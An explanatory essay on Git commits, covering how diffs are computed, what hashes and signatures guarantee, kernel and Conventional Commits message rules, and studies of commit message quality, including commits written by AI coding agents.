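# Version control commits: the computed change, the written message, and whether the pair suits the work of AI agents

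## How a commit joins a computed change to a written message

Version control records every version of a set of files, along with who changed them and when, so that people can see how a project developed, work on it in parallel and undo mistakes. Over 90% of developers report using Git, a free version control program, according to Glodny (2025) in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*. Git keeps a project in a repository, a folder that holds the files and their history, and each commit adds to that history. Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, describes commits as "timestamped bundles of changes" that come with a message and an author. Most users picture commits this way, but Git actually stores each one as a snapshot of the project's files.

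Take a program that sends files to a server and gives up after three failed attempts. Users on slow connections complain that their uploads time out. A developer opens the file that holds the setting, raises the retry limit from 3 to 5, and makes a commit with the message "Fix timeout on slow uploads". Anyone who later asks Git for the change gets this:

```
-MAX_RETRIES = 3
+MAX_RETRIES = 5
```

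These two lines are a diff, a list of the lines removed (minus) and added (plus) between two versions. Git computes it by comparing the files, without input from the developer. The commit message is free text, so she could have typed anything.

The diff and the message overlap very little. The diff shows that 3 became 5, but contains nothing about uploads or timeouts. Readers can learn from the message that there was a problem and that the developer thinks she has solved it, but not that she changed a number. Git never compares the two. The word "fix" is also partly a prediction, because two more attempts may rescue an upload that fails at random, but if an upload times out at the same point on every attempt, they will only make the user wait longer.

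Programmers usually expect a commit message to explain what changed and why, and comparing files cannot supply the reason. AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands with little human input, now make commits too and often write both the code and the message. It therefore matters what the computed change and the message can each establish, and whether a similar pairing could work when an agent alters a database or sends an email.

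Version control systems paired changes with written messages three decades before Git. Marc Rochkind's Source Code Control System (SCCS), which he described in 1975, kept the successive changes to a file and took a comment from the programmer with each one, so the record held a reason as well as a name and date. Walter Tichy's Revision Control System (RCS), the subject of a 1985 paper, also prompted for a log message when someone checked in a new revision. RCS began as a set of scripts on top of UNIX utilities and tracked each file separately, as Glodny recounts. CVS later let people collaborate through a central server. Git came in 2005 and is one of several distributed systems, in which every user holds the whole history; The Architecture of Open Source Applications also lists Bazaar, Darcs, Fossil, Mercurial and Veracity. The main difference for the message was that in Git it belonged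 to a state of the entire project, rather than to one revision of one file as in RCS.

### What a commit contains

Git's reference documentation shows a complete commit in which a user named Maya adds a README file. The commit is a few lines of text containing the ID of a directory tree, the ID of a parent commit, an author line, a committer line and the message "Add README". The commit records the time as 1759173425, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, with a time zone offset. That is about 3:15 p.m. on 29 September 2025 in Maya's time zone.

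The retry-limit commit has the same fields.

| Field | In the retry-limit commit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Every tracked file, with the limit at 5 | Git computes it from the files the developer selected |
| Parent | The preceding commit, with the limit at 3 | Git fills it in from her current place in the history |
| Author and date | Her name, her email address, the time of the change | She declares the name; the date comes from her computer's clock unless she sets another |
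| Committer and date | The same person and time here | As for the author |
| Message | "Fix timeout on slow uploads" | She declares it |

A commit's author and committer can differ. In some projects that exchange changes by email, such as the Linux kernel, one person writes a change and another records it. Git copies each name from a settings file on the user's machine, as the walkthrough in Packt's *writing a commit object to the database* shows, and nobody checks it. A developer who enters a colleague's name and address in that file will produce commits in the colleague's name, and can backdate them by resetting the clock. Someone using Git's low-level commands can also choose the parent commit, which the Packt walkthrough passes in by hand.

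The snapshot is computed in a stronger sense, but a person first chooses what goes into it. Git commits only the files the user has placed in the index, or staging area. If our developer also edited a settings file for the test server and forgot to stage it, the commit would contain the old version of that file, and the diff would not show the omission.

### Snapshots, and diffs on request

A Git commit points to the complete state of the tracked files. When someone asks to see the commit, Git also fetches the parent's snapshot and calculates the diff between the two. Many users think of a commit as a stored diff, and GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) traces much of the confusion around Git to this belief.

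Git's snapshots share unchanged files, which avoids most of the waste of storing everything each time. Git stores each version of a file as an object with its own ID, and a snapshot is a tree of directories whose entries point to those IDs. In the documentation's example, a commit that changes 2 files in a repository of 1,000 adds two new file objects and reuses the other 998. As *do we think of git commits as diffs snapshots or histories* (2024) explains, Git also compresses its storage by keeping some file versions as differences from others, so people who suspect that there are "really" diffs underneath are partly right. But these are not the diffs between a commit and its predecessor, and Git never has to replay 10,000 changes to recover the current state.

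Other systems, such as Darcs and Pijul, store and manipulate the changes themselves. A Git commit stores a state that software can compare with any other state, so it has no single built-in diff. A merge commit, which joins two lines of development, has at least two parents and therefore a different diff against each.

Git also uses snapshots to undo a change. Suppose that a month later five retries turn out to overload the server, and by then other people have edited the same file. Restoring the old snapshot would discard their edits. Git instead performs what Glodny describes as a single three-way merge, which takes a base version and two variants of it and combines what each variant changed. The base is the commit to undo, with the limit at 5. One variant is that commit's parent, which differs from the base only in having a limit of 3, and the other is the current state of the project.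 The result keeps the later edits and returns the limit to 3, and Git records it as a new commit with its own message.

### The shortest edit script

Git's default diff algorithm is based on *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986). It treats each file as a sequence of lines and looks for the shortest edit script, which is the smallest set of deletions and insertions that turns the old sequence into the new one.

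The key idea is the longest common subsequence: the longest series of lines that occur in both files in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. Those lines can stay. Let the old file have N lines, the new one M, and the longest common subsequence L. Everything else in the old file must go, which takes N − L deletions, and everything else in the new file must come in, which takes M − L insertions. The minimum number of edits is therefore

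D = N + M − 2L.

If the file with the retry limit has 40 lines before and after the change, and 39 of them are unchanged, then D = 40 + 40 − 78 = 2, which counts the one minus line and the one plus line above. Git always treats a changed line as a deletion and an insertion because it doesn't count partial matches between lines.

Myers illustrates the method with letters in place of lines. The old sequence is ABCABBA (N = 7) and the new one CBABAC (M = 6). A longest common subsequence is CABA, so L = 4 and D = 7 + 6 − 8 = 5. The script, with positions counted in the old sequence, is:

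- delete the 1st symbol (A) and the 2nd (B)
- insert B after the 3rd
- delete the 6th (B)
- insert C after the 7th

To find such a script, the algorithm lays the two sequences along the sides of a grid. A step to the right deletes a symbol from the old sequence, and a step down inserts one from the new. Where the symbols match, a diagonal step keeps the symbol. The shortest script is the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest non-diagonal steps. The search starts with no edits and allows one more each round, finding how far a path can get if it follows diagonals whenever possible. It stops when a path reaches the bottom right corner, which for the retry limit happens in the round with two edits. Running time grows roughly with file length times the number of edits, so small changes are quick to compute even in large files. Myers reported comparing two sequences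 of 1.5 million bytes, more than 500 edits apart, in under two minutes on a VAX minicomputer. On a current laptop, Glodny measured less than half a millisecond for 95% of ordinary diffs.

### How exact a diff is

Applying a diff to the old file produces exactly the new file. The diff does not necessarily match the edits the author made, because several different diffs can turn the same old file into the same new one.

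The formula determines the number of edits but not where they occur, and Myers's own example has more than one answer. BABA is also a common subsequence of length 4. Keeping those letters gives another five-edit script, but this one deletes the C in the middle of the old sequence and inserts a new C at each end.

Git offers four algorithms for choosing among the possibilities: myers, minimal, patience and histogram. The last two start from lines that are rare in the file, such as the opening line of a function, on the theory that readers would rather see those shown as unchanged than a closing brace. Glodny ran all four on 163,974 pairs of file versions from the history of Git's own source code. The three that do not aim strictly for the shortest diff produced a longer one than necessary in 1.5% to 1.7% of cases, and those diffs were about 5% too long on average. The minimal option did not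 always find the shortest diff either, because of an old shortcut that affected about 1.3% of the diffs in that history. Glodny's correction went into Git 2.50 in 2025. He also constructed a case in which moving one line makes the histogram algorithm mark the whole rest of the file as changed, and he saw milder versions of this in real commits that moved a block of code.

In *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019) compared the myers and histogram algorithms on every commit in the main branches of 14 open-source Java projects. The number of added or deleted lines differed in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits, depending on the project, and the location of the changed lines differed in 2.8% to 13.9%. A commit counted as different if any file in it differed, so the shares per file are lower (0.8% to 6.2% for the line counts). The choice of algorithm also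 affected a standard research technique that traces a bug to its origin by finding the earlier commit that added the lines the bug fix deleted. In 10 Apache projects, the two algorithms led to different lines for 6.0% to 13.3% of the bug-fixing commits. In the 52 earlier studies that Nugroho and colleagues surveyed, no one had considered any algorithm but the default.

"How Different Are Different Diff Algorithms in Git?" recommends histogram for code. Two of its authors compared 377 pairs of diffs by hand and preferred histogram in 62.6% of those that concerned code, against 16.9% for myers. For other text, they mostly saw no difference. The sample came only from files on which the algorithms had already disagreed, so these percentages don't describe diffs in general. In one example, a developer moved an if-statement into a new method. Histogram's diff had 13 changed lines and myers's had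 11, but histogram's made the move visible.

This doesn't affect the change to the retry limit, because the four algorithms nearly always agree when an edit is small and the text around it is unchanged. They can disagree when code is moved or reordered, and the reviewer then sees only one of several possible reconstructions of the change.

Git infers renames instead of recording them. When one file disappears and another appears, Git computes how similar their contents are and by default reports a rename if the score is at least 50%. A developer who renames a file and rewrites most of it will see a deletion and an unrelated new file.

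Some files have no readable diff. Git compares text line by line, and an image or a compiled program has no meaningful lines. According to the manual text in *diff-options.txt*, Git prints two dashes for a binary file where it would normally count the added and deleted lines. The two snapshots still hold both versions exactly, but a reviewer needs another tool to understand what changed.

A snapshot leaves out any files that nobody told Git to track. In *what is a snapshot?*, Oakley (2016) likens it to a zip archive of all the tracked files. It also leaves out the effects of running the program. If the developer tested her change by uploading a large file to the live server, or restarted that server afterwards, the commit contains no record of it, so even a correct diff can omit most of what happened.

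### What the hash binds together

Git identifies every object in a repository by a cryptographic hash of its type and contents. A hash function turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different string, and finding two inputs with the same string should be infeasible. A commit's contents include the IDs of its snapshot and parent, the names, the dates and the message. Its ID therefore covers both the files and the message, so changing the message from "Fix timeout on slow uploads" to "Raise retry limit to 5" would change the ID.

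Each commit also contains its parent's ID, which depends on the grandparent's, and so on back to the start of the project. Rewording an old message therefore gives that commit and all its descendants new IDs.

People do rewrite history, using tools that Git supplies. Amending a commit creates a new one with the same parent and leaves the old one untouched. In April 2026, Git 2.54 introduced an experimental command, `git history reword`, that replaces a message without touching the working files, as Linuxiac's *Git 2.54 Released With New git history Command* reports. By September, according to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), a companion command could delete a commit from the middle of a history and rebuild its descendants in one step. Willison advises readers to treat the history as "a deliberately authored story" rather than a permanent record of events. The old commits remain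 recoverable for a while through the reflog, a local log that Git doesn't share with other machines. Once the reflog entries expire, Git may delete those commits. Anyone who kept a copy or wrote down an old ID can easily detect a rewrite, but someone who first downloads the repository afterwards sees a consistent chain.

The guarantee is also no stronger than the hash function, as LWN notes in its coverage of Git's development. Git has used SHA-1 since 2005, and researchers have since demonstrated collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same hash, as Help Net Security's *Git 2.51* notes. An attacker who could craft a suitable collision could replace one file with another without changing the ID. The remedy is a newer function, SHA-256, which will become the default for new repositories in Git 3.0, according to the project's list of breaking changes. The developers now plan to release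 that version in spring 2027. Much of the delay came from the hosting services. GitLab has supported SHA-256 for about a year, and GitHub has only announced a private beta.

Developers can sign commits to show who made them, which a hash doesn't do. OpenNET's *Выпуск системы управления исходными текстами Git 2.54* lists signing alongside the chained hashes as protection against later changes. The signer's software combines the contents of the commit with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature on the retry-limit commit would prove that a holder of the key signed this snapshot with this message, name and date. The holder might be the developer, a thief with her laptop, or a program that she allowed to use the key. The signature wouldn't prove that the date is correct, because the signer sets it, or that the message "Fix timeout on slow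 uploads" is true, because it would be valid even if the uploads still timed out.

### Pull requests and squash merges

In most teams, the developer would commit to a branch, a line of development separate from the project's main line, and then open a pull request on a service such as GitHub. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits. It has its own title and description, and colleagues can discuss it before anyone accepts it. Suppose her branch has three commits, one that raises the limit, one that adds a test and one that corrects a typo in the test. She explains in the pull request's description which customers complained and why she chose five attempts.

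Whoever accepts the proposal can choose an ordinary merge, which keeps all three commits and their messages, or a squash merge, which replaces them with one new commit that has one message and a new ID. Both produce the same files and the same overall diff. After a squash merge, though, the main history keeps only as much of the three original messages as somebody puts into the new one.

The pull request description is in an even weaker position, because a pull request is not one of Git's four kinds of object (commits, trees, file contents and tags). The hosting service stores the description in its own database, outside the chain of hashes, where its author can usually edit it later without changing any commit's ID. Unless someone copies the description into the commit message, a colleague who has only the repository can see that the limit went from 3 to 5 to fix a timeout, but has to guess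 why the author chose 5.

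## What written rules ask of commits and messages

The Linux kernel project avoids this problem by keeping the explanation in the commit message. Contributors email each change as a patch, which is a diff with a written description above it. When a maintainer accepts the patch, the description becomes the commit message. The rules for writing these messages in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* are a good guide to what working programmers need from them, because the rules are meant to serve readers who may come to a message years later with no memory of the discussion.

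Even for a one-line fix, the contributor has to start the message with the problem and its effect on users. Most Linux machines run kernels whose maintainers pick only certain patches from the main project, and those maintainers need to know whether the problem affects them. Anyone who claims a gain in speed or memory should give numbers and mention any downsides. The contributor then describes the technical details of the change in plain English.

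Reviewers use the written description of a change to check that the code does what its author meant, so the description is useful even though the diff already shows the exact change. If a developer writes "raise the retry limit from 3 to 5" and the diff shows 50, the reviewer can see that something is wrong. With only the diff, 50 would look deliberate.

The first line of the message should be in the imperative and at most 70 to 75 characters long. It should cover both what the commit changes and why, because people later skim thousands of these lines in a list. "Fix timeout on slow uploads" gives the reason but not the change. "Raise upload retry limit to fix timeouts on slow connections" gives both in 60 characters.

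### One change per commit

Kernel developers also want each patch to be what programmers call an atomic commit, one that contains a single logical change. A contributor who makes the same change to many files should send one patch, while a bug fix and a speed improvement for the same driver should go in separate patches.

Limiting a commit to one change makes that change easier to undo. Suppose the retry-limit commit had also fixed a bug that garbled file names. When five retries turned out to overload the server, reverting the commit would have brought the bug back.

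Separating unrelated changes also helps reviewers. The Linux kernel's posting guide describes a patch that fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some data structures and reformats the code, and warns that people may well pass over the patch and lose the fix. A controlled study by Tao and Kim, cited in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), provides some support for this. Participants answered review questions more accurately when they saw a mixed change as separate groups of related edits.

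Contributors may not edit code in the same patch that moves it to another file. A line-by-line diff shows a moved block as deleted in one place and added in another, so a small edit inside the block is easy to miss.

A series of atomic commits usually doesn't record how the work happened. According to the Linux kernel documentation, reviewers want self-contained changes, "not the path you took to get to those changes". Someone who tried two approaches before finding one that worked submits only the third. Notes on what changed between rounds of review go below a line of three hyphens, and Git drops them when the maintainer applies the patch.

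### Finding a faulty commit by bisection

Atomic commits are especially useful when nobody knows which change caused a bug. Suppose a server worked normally at one version, is overloaded now, and there are 1,024 commits in between. Git's `bisect` command picks a commit in the middle for the developer to test. If the server is overloaded there, that commit or an earlier one caused the problem. Otherwise, a later one did. Either way, 512 candidates remain. The next test leaves 256, and ten tests leave one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, N candidates take about log₂ N tests, so a million commits would need only 20.

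The developer's gain depends on the size of the commit she ends up with. She has practically found the bug if the commit contains two changed lines, but she still has most of the search to do if it contains 4,000 lines of mixed changes.

Bisection relies on the bug persisting once introduced, and on the developer being able to run the versions Git picks. If a version doesn't start, she can't test it for the bug. Git lets her skip it, but the search may then end with several commits that could have introduced the bug. The kernel therefore has to build and run after every patch in a series, not just the last.

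This limits how finely anyone can split a change. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, switching a program's default storage from "local" to "sqlite" takes two edits, one to the list of available options and one to the name of the default. With only one of the edits, the program looks for a name that isn't in the list and crashes when it loads. So the two edits belong in one commit, while an unrelated edit to the logging level can have its own.

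Jiang and colleagues count a Python project as runnable if a testing tool can find and load its tests, even if some of the tests then fail. A runnable version may therefore still be wrong, but it is enough for bisection, which can use a failed test as a result.

They also tried bisection on 453 patches in which coding agents had broken tests that used to pass. Their software split each patch into runnable commits and used bisection to identify a suspect commit. When two other AI models attempted repairs with the split history and the suspect commit, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. The gains are modest, and it isn't clear how much came from bisection, because the models also received the smaller diffs and their messages.

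### Trailers

Kernel developers end a commit message with trailers, which are lines of the form "Key: value" that software can extract. Most trailers are statements by a particular person.

| Trailer | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | The signer has the right to submit or pass on the code |
| Acked-by | The person approves the patch, or at least the part that affects their own code |
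| Tested-by | The person ran the patch successfully in some environment |
| Reviewed-by | The person reviewed the patch and knows of no serious remaining problem |
| Fixes | The patch repairs a fault that a named earlier commit introduced |

A Signed-off-by line refers to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement. The signer certifies that they wrote the contribution, based it on work whose license allows this use, or received it unmodified from someone who certified one of these things. They also accept that the record is public and permanent. Each person who handles the patch on its way to the main project adds a line, so the lines should show the patch's route. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works.

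Under the kernel's rules, a Reviewed-by tag is a statement of opinion about a change's quality. Reviewers expressly do not guarantee that the change will achieve its purpose.

The Fixes tag gives the first 12 characters of the ID of the earlier commit that introduced the bug, followed by that commit's summary line. The team that maintains older kernel versions uses the tag to decide which versions need the fix. The tag is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the named commit and its parent to see whether the bug is present in the commit and absent from the parent.

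These lines are not cryptographic signatures. Git can add Signed-off-by automatically, but it takes the name from the same unchecked settings as the author field. The author normally copies Reviewed-by from the reviewer's email into the next version of the patch, and should delete it if the patch has since changed substantially. A reader has to check the mailing list archive to confirm that a review took place. The kernel now also has an Assisted-by trailer for work done with AI tools.

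### The grammar of Conventional Commits

Conventional Commits 1.0.0 is a set of rules for messages that any project can adopt. Its main purpose is to let software act on them. A message has this form:

```
<type>[optional scope]: <description>

[optional body]

[optional footer(s)]
```

The type is a noun that classifies the change. Authors must use `fix` for a bug fix and `feat` for a new feature, and they may use other types, such as `docs` or `refactor`, or invent their own. The scope names the part of the code, the description summarizes the change and the body adds context. Footers closely resemble trailers. The retry-limit message could become:

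```
fix(upload): raise retry limit from 3 to 5

Users on slow connections report that their uploads time out.
Two more attempts should rescue uploads that fail at random.

Fixes: 3f9c1d7a2b40 ("feat(upload): give up after 3 attempts")
```

Release software can work out the next version number from commit messages. Many projects use semantic versioning, in which a version such as 2.4.1 consists of a major, a minor and a patch number. A `fix` raises the patch number to give 2.4.2, a `feat` raises the minor number to give 2.5.0, and a change that breaks other people's programs raises the major number to give 3.0.0. The author marks a breaking change with an exclamation mark before the colon in the message's first line, or with a footer that starts with `BREAKING CHANGE:`. If a release contains several commits, the largest step applies. Other programs compile release notes from the same messages,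 which is why ReactiveUI's *Commit Message Convention* asks for consistent formatting.

These programs don't need the diff. semvertag's *Conventional Commits strategy* describes a tool that reads only the message and, by default, raises no version number for types such as `chore` (routine maintenance). Our developer could reasonably call the higher retry limit a `fix`, a `feat` or a `chore`, and the same two changed lines would then lead to version 2.4.2, version 2.5.0 or no new version, respectively.

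### Adoption, and disputes over types

The format has spread quickly. *ComBeautify* (Raj, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) examined 20.76 million commits made since 2017 in 6,500 popular open-source repositories and found it in 24.58% of them. The share rose from 16.3% in 2017 to 35.9% in 2025. TypeScript projects had the highest share, at 53.9%.

These figures are probably too high, because the search counted any message that began with a label and a colon. It would match "x86: fix eflags tracking", which the kernel's rules give as an example of a good subject line, even though the kernel has its own convention. In the database project CockroachDB, the most common label is `sql`, the name of a component. Still, the search was the same for every year, so overcounting doesn't easily explain the rise.

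*A First Look at Conventional Commits Classification*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, gives a much lower figure using a stricter count. It includes only projects that link to the specification in their documentation and declare it as their convention. By 2023, 116 of 3,058 leading projects did so, or just under 4%. This count misses projects that use the format without linking to the specification. Coding agents probably now add to the format's use. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), 513 of 790 sampled commits co-authored by Anthropic's agent Claude Code followed it, or 65%.

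Developers often disagree about which type to use. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 194 issues in the specification's own repository and 100 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and found that confusion over types was the most common difficulty. One cause is that some types name a purpose (`fix`, `feat`) and others name the thing changed (`docs`, `test`). Someone who corrects a wrong instruction in the manual could reasonably use either `fix` or `docs`.

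The same routine task therefore gets different labels. Raj and colleagues searched for messages about updating dependencies, the outside software that a project relies on, and found five common types. About 67% of these commits were `chore`, 25% were `fix` and 7% were `build`. With semvertag's default settings, a quarter of the updates would produce a new release and most of the others would not. Some of this variation is legitimate, since an update can fix a bug and each project may be consistent in its own way. In all twenty projects of the study's main test, a model that learned from the project's own history predicted types better than one trained on a mixture of projects. But labels also vary within projects. Contributors to freeCodeCamp use both `feat` and `feature`, although the project's guidelines specify `feat`.

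*Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) points out that a commit can have only one type, so if it fixes a bug and also changes the automated build, the type leaves out one of those changes. The specification recommends going back and making separate commits where possible. The format therefore encourages atomic commits, though authors can still choose one type without splitting the commit.

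### What a program can check

A short text pattern can check the format, and many projects run this check automatically. Raj and colleagues found 46,849 repositories that use one popular tool for testing whether pull requests follow Conventional Commits. Because the check covers only the format, it would accept "fix(upload): make all uploads instant" as readily as our developer's message.

It would also accept a wrong type. Zeng and colleagues give an example from the database project InfluxDB, "feat(storage): remove unnecessary lines from verify-wal test". Deleting lines from a test adds no feature, but release software that relies on the label would report a new feature and raise the minor version number.

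Building the project and running its tests after each commit provides evidence about the code. Our developer could add a test that simulates a slow, unreliable connection and fails with three attempts but passes with five. The test would support the claim that her change helps in that case, but it wouldn't show that real users had this problem or that she made the change for that reason. She might have raised the limit to hide a server fault before a demonstration, and the diff, test and message could be the same.

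The Linux kernel's rules ask contributors to make claims specific enough for a person to check. Performance claims should include numbers that others can try to reproduce, and bug fixes should link to the bug report. The kernel also has an automated style checker, but contributors may leave a violation in place if the code looks better that way and they can justify it.

A false message can mislead later readers even when the code is sound. In one repair attempt that Jiang and colleagues studied, an AI agent found the correct repair but kept reconsidering it because it conflicted with a misleading commit message.

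### Labels without reasons

Critics of Conventional Commits object that it standardizes the less useful part of the message. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026), which proposes trailers for recording decisions, argues that readers can learn what happened from a type and a short description, but almost nothing about why. The essay *Conventional Commits considered harmful* questions whether the format communicates anything that ordinary descriptive messages don't.

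Authors can give their reasons in the body of the message, and a project can require them to do so. In one set of rules, Apache uses the same kind of header and tells authors to include their motivation in the body. But the specification makes the body optional, and many authors evidently skip it. The average message in Raj and colleagues' data is 91 characters long, which leaves little room for an explanation after the header.

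*On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) provides some evidence for both sides. The study graded 50,673 messages from security fixes by searching for useful terms, such as the ID of the vulnerability or words that describe the flaw. Only 8.5% of the messages in the Conventional Commits format reached one of the two highest grades that any message received, compared with 24.3% of the rest. But a smaller share of them received the lowest grade, for messages with no useful terms (4.7% compared with 8.7%).

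Neither result is conclusive. "Fix" is one of the terms that count, so a message may escape the lowest grade because of its label alone. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the kind of project, because most of the other messages came from operating systems such as Ubuntu and Linux, where messages tend to be more detailed anyway. In the Linux group, which has the kernel's demanding rules but not this format, about 40% of messages reached the two highest grades, compared with 8% for npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. This fits the view that asking authors for an explanation improves messages more than asking for a label, though the study measured security terms and not whether the messages gave reasons.

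## What repository studies find about human commits

Repository studies examine the messages and code in existing commit histories, usually with little or no input from the people who wrote them. Someone has to read a message to judge whether it explains a change. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sampled 1,649 messages from five popular Java projects and concluded that about 44% failed to explain what had changed, why it had changed, or both. Repository studies have also found commits that mix several purposes under one message, and labels that don't fit the change.

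### Messages with something missing

To define a good message, Tian and colleagues reviewed 46 research papers and advice found through Google, and surveyed 30 experienced developers. About 93% of the developers wanted both a summary of the change and the reason for it. Messages can therefore be sorted into four categories by whether they include the summary, the reason, both or neither, shown here with the retry limit as the example.

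| Category | Example | Average share in the five projects |
|---|---|---|
| What and why | "Raise upload retry limit to fix timeouts on slow connections" | 56% |
| What only | "Raise retry limit from 3 to 5" | 28% |
| Why only | "Fix timeout on slow uploads" | 12% |
| Neither | "Polish" | 4% |

The sample left out messages written by bots. During the sorting, the researchers also removed 52 commits that contained more than one change, which left 1,597. Two of them sorted the messages separately and disagreed on only 66. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

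κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of messages on which the two researchers agreed, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. They scored 0.91, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Thirty outside developers then labeled four messages each, and their answers matched the researchers' in 102 of 120 cases, or 85%. So the categories are fairly clear, though less so to people who didn't work out the rules together.

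In the five projects behind the 44% average, the share of messages that fell short ranged from about 18% to about 58%. Tian and colleagues chose active projects with many contributors because they expected good messages from them, so the figure for ordinary projects may well be higher. In *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023), 67.6% of the commits that students made from the command line gave no reason, compared with about a third of the messages in the five Java projects.

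The 44% also depends on two lenient decisions. Tian and colleagues didn't require a message to give a reason they thought was obvious, as in "fix typo a->an", or to describe a change that was easy to see in the diff. Our developer's original message might have passed, because her diff has two lines. They also accepted a link to an issue report or pull request as a why, since such pages usually explain the motivation at length.

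The researchers looked more closely at 271 of the messages they had rated as good. In 19 of them, a link was the only reason given. Another 49 gave no reason, but the researchers considered it obvious. Together, these make up a quarter of the messages examined. If the 271 are typical, requiring a reason in words would lower the share of good messages from 56% to about 42%.

A corrected typo needs no explanation, so the stricter count would be unfair to some authors. But the lenient one sometimes goes too far. The study quotes one message from the "obvious" group that announces consistent formatting, a cleanup and the end of support for version 8 of Java's development kit. The formatting needs no explanation, but people still using version 8 would probably have wanted to know why support was ending.

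Linked pages may also disappear. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) found that between 34% and 43% of the links in three samples led to pages that no longer existed. Those samples include links to tutorials, company websites and many other kinds of pages. A link to a project's own issue tracker probably lasts longer, but it still leaves the reason for the change outside the repository. In *Commit Message Matters*, Li and Ahmed (2023) found several quality problems that could keep linked pages from explaining why a change was made. They therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages automatically, to consider the contents of the linked page along with the message.

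### How authors give reasons

Tian and colleagues also examined how developers explained the reasons for their changes in 252 good messages. In bug fixes, the most common approach was to describe the problem (46%), for example by naming the situation in which a web server would crash a client. Developers who added functions or adapted the code to a new environment more often implied the need (40%), perhaps by calling the change a step toward a larger feature. Of the messages for changes that only tidied or polished something, 34% gave no reason.

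That last group includes refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The researchers treated the reason as common sense, and it often is. But a reader who sees "clean up upload code" has to trust that uploads still behave as before, and an explanation might help her check.

Prompting authors seems to improve their commit messages. In *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects*, some students used an application that the researchers had modified to nudge them toward better messages. Of the messages written with that version, 76% said both what changed and why, while over 80% of those written with the official version gave no why. The study counted whether a reason was present, so it doesn't show whether the students gave their real reasons or typed something plausible to satisfy the form.

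### Trends over time, and the link with bugs

Li and Ahmed used their classifier to follow message quality over time. Overall quality fell, while developers believed that they were writing better messages.

Messages for security fixes show a similar decline. Islam and Zacchiroli graded messages by their useful security terms, repeating a 2023 study by Reis and colleagues with new data and their own software. Among GitHub messages up to August 2022, 55.6% received one of the two lowest grades, close to the 56.7% in the original study. When they extended the period to October 2025, the share rose to 58.6%.

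The longer period contains the shorter one, so comparing them understates the change. Subtracting the earlier messages leaves 9,940 from after August 2022, and 63% of those received one of the two lowest grades, a sizable drop in quality. The mix of projects that publish security fixes may have changed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that individual developers have become more careless. The mix clearly matters, because on hosts other than GitHub, including the Linux kernel's own server, only 22% of messages received one of those two grades.

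None of the 50,673 messages received the top grade, which requires a vulnerability ID, the type of weakness, its severity and three other kinds of term. A message could explain a fix well and still miss that standard. The standard was designed for teams that find, classify and rank security patches, often with software, and a missing ID is an obstacle to that work.

Researchers have also studied whether poor messages accompany faulty code. *The Relationship between Commit Message Detail and Defect Proneness in Java Projects* (2016) used 342 GitHub repositories to build models that predict which commits contain bugs. Adding data on message length and content significantly improved the models' explanatory power in 43% to 80% of the projects. Li and Ahmed likewise report that message quality affects how prone software is to defects.

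Commit messages carry some information about risk, but this doesn't show that writing better ones prevents bugs. Someone who doesn't fully understand her change will probably describe it vaguely and also make more errors in the code. A long message may even be a warning sign, if the author wrote so much because the change was difficult. We can't tell from existing histories what would have happened if the same person had made the same change with a different message.

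### Commits with more than one purpose

Tian and colleagues removed 52 commits, 3% of their sample, because they contained more than one change. Most other estimates of such tangled commits are far higher. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier counts by Herzig and Zeller, Nguyen and colleagues, Tao and Kim, Kochhar and colleagues, and Mills and colleagues, and adds its own.

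| Study | Unit counted | Tangled or outside the fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Commits of any kind | 52 of 1,649 | 3% |
| Herzig and Zeller | Bug-fixing commits | 298 of 3,047, with 2,498 undecided | At least 10% |
| Tao and Kim | Commits in four projects | 78 of 453 | 17% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Bug-fixing commits | 297 of 1,296 | 23% |
| Kochhar and colleagues | File changes in bug-fixing commits | 140 of 498 | 28% |
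| Mills and colleagues | File changes in bug-fixing commits | 1,157 of 2,311 | 50% |
| Herbold and colleagues | Changed lines in bug-fixing commits | 191,294 to 217,130 of 289,904 | 66% to 75% |

Much of the spread in tangling rates comes from whether studies count commits, files or lines. Suppose our developer makes a sensible commit that raises the retry limit and adds a 20-line test in a separate file. Someone who counts commits will see one purpose and no tangling. Someone who counts files may decide that only one of the two contributes to the fix, so half the file changes are tangled. If they count lines instead, only 2 of the 22 changed lines belong to the fix, and 91% don't.

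The results also depend on how a study defines a purpose. Herzig and Zeller apparently ignored changes to documentation and spacing. Mills and colleagues counted all added code as tangled, even when it fixed the bug, because they wanted to know which existing files a bug report should lead to. Without that rule, the share they counted as tangled could be as low as 32%.

Herzig and Zeller could classify only 549 of their 3,047 commits, and 54% of those 549 were tangled. The overall share would be just under 10% if all the undecided commits had a single purpose, and 92% if all of them were tangled. Herbold and colleagues give the study's own estimate as at least 15%, which is higher than the minimum possible from these counts alone.

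Herbold and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by having people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Each commit went to four of the 64 participating researchers and programmers, who each marked every changed line as part of the fix, a test, documentation, whitespace, refactoring or an unrelated improvement. A label counted if at least three of the four chose it.

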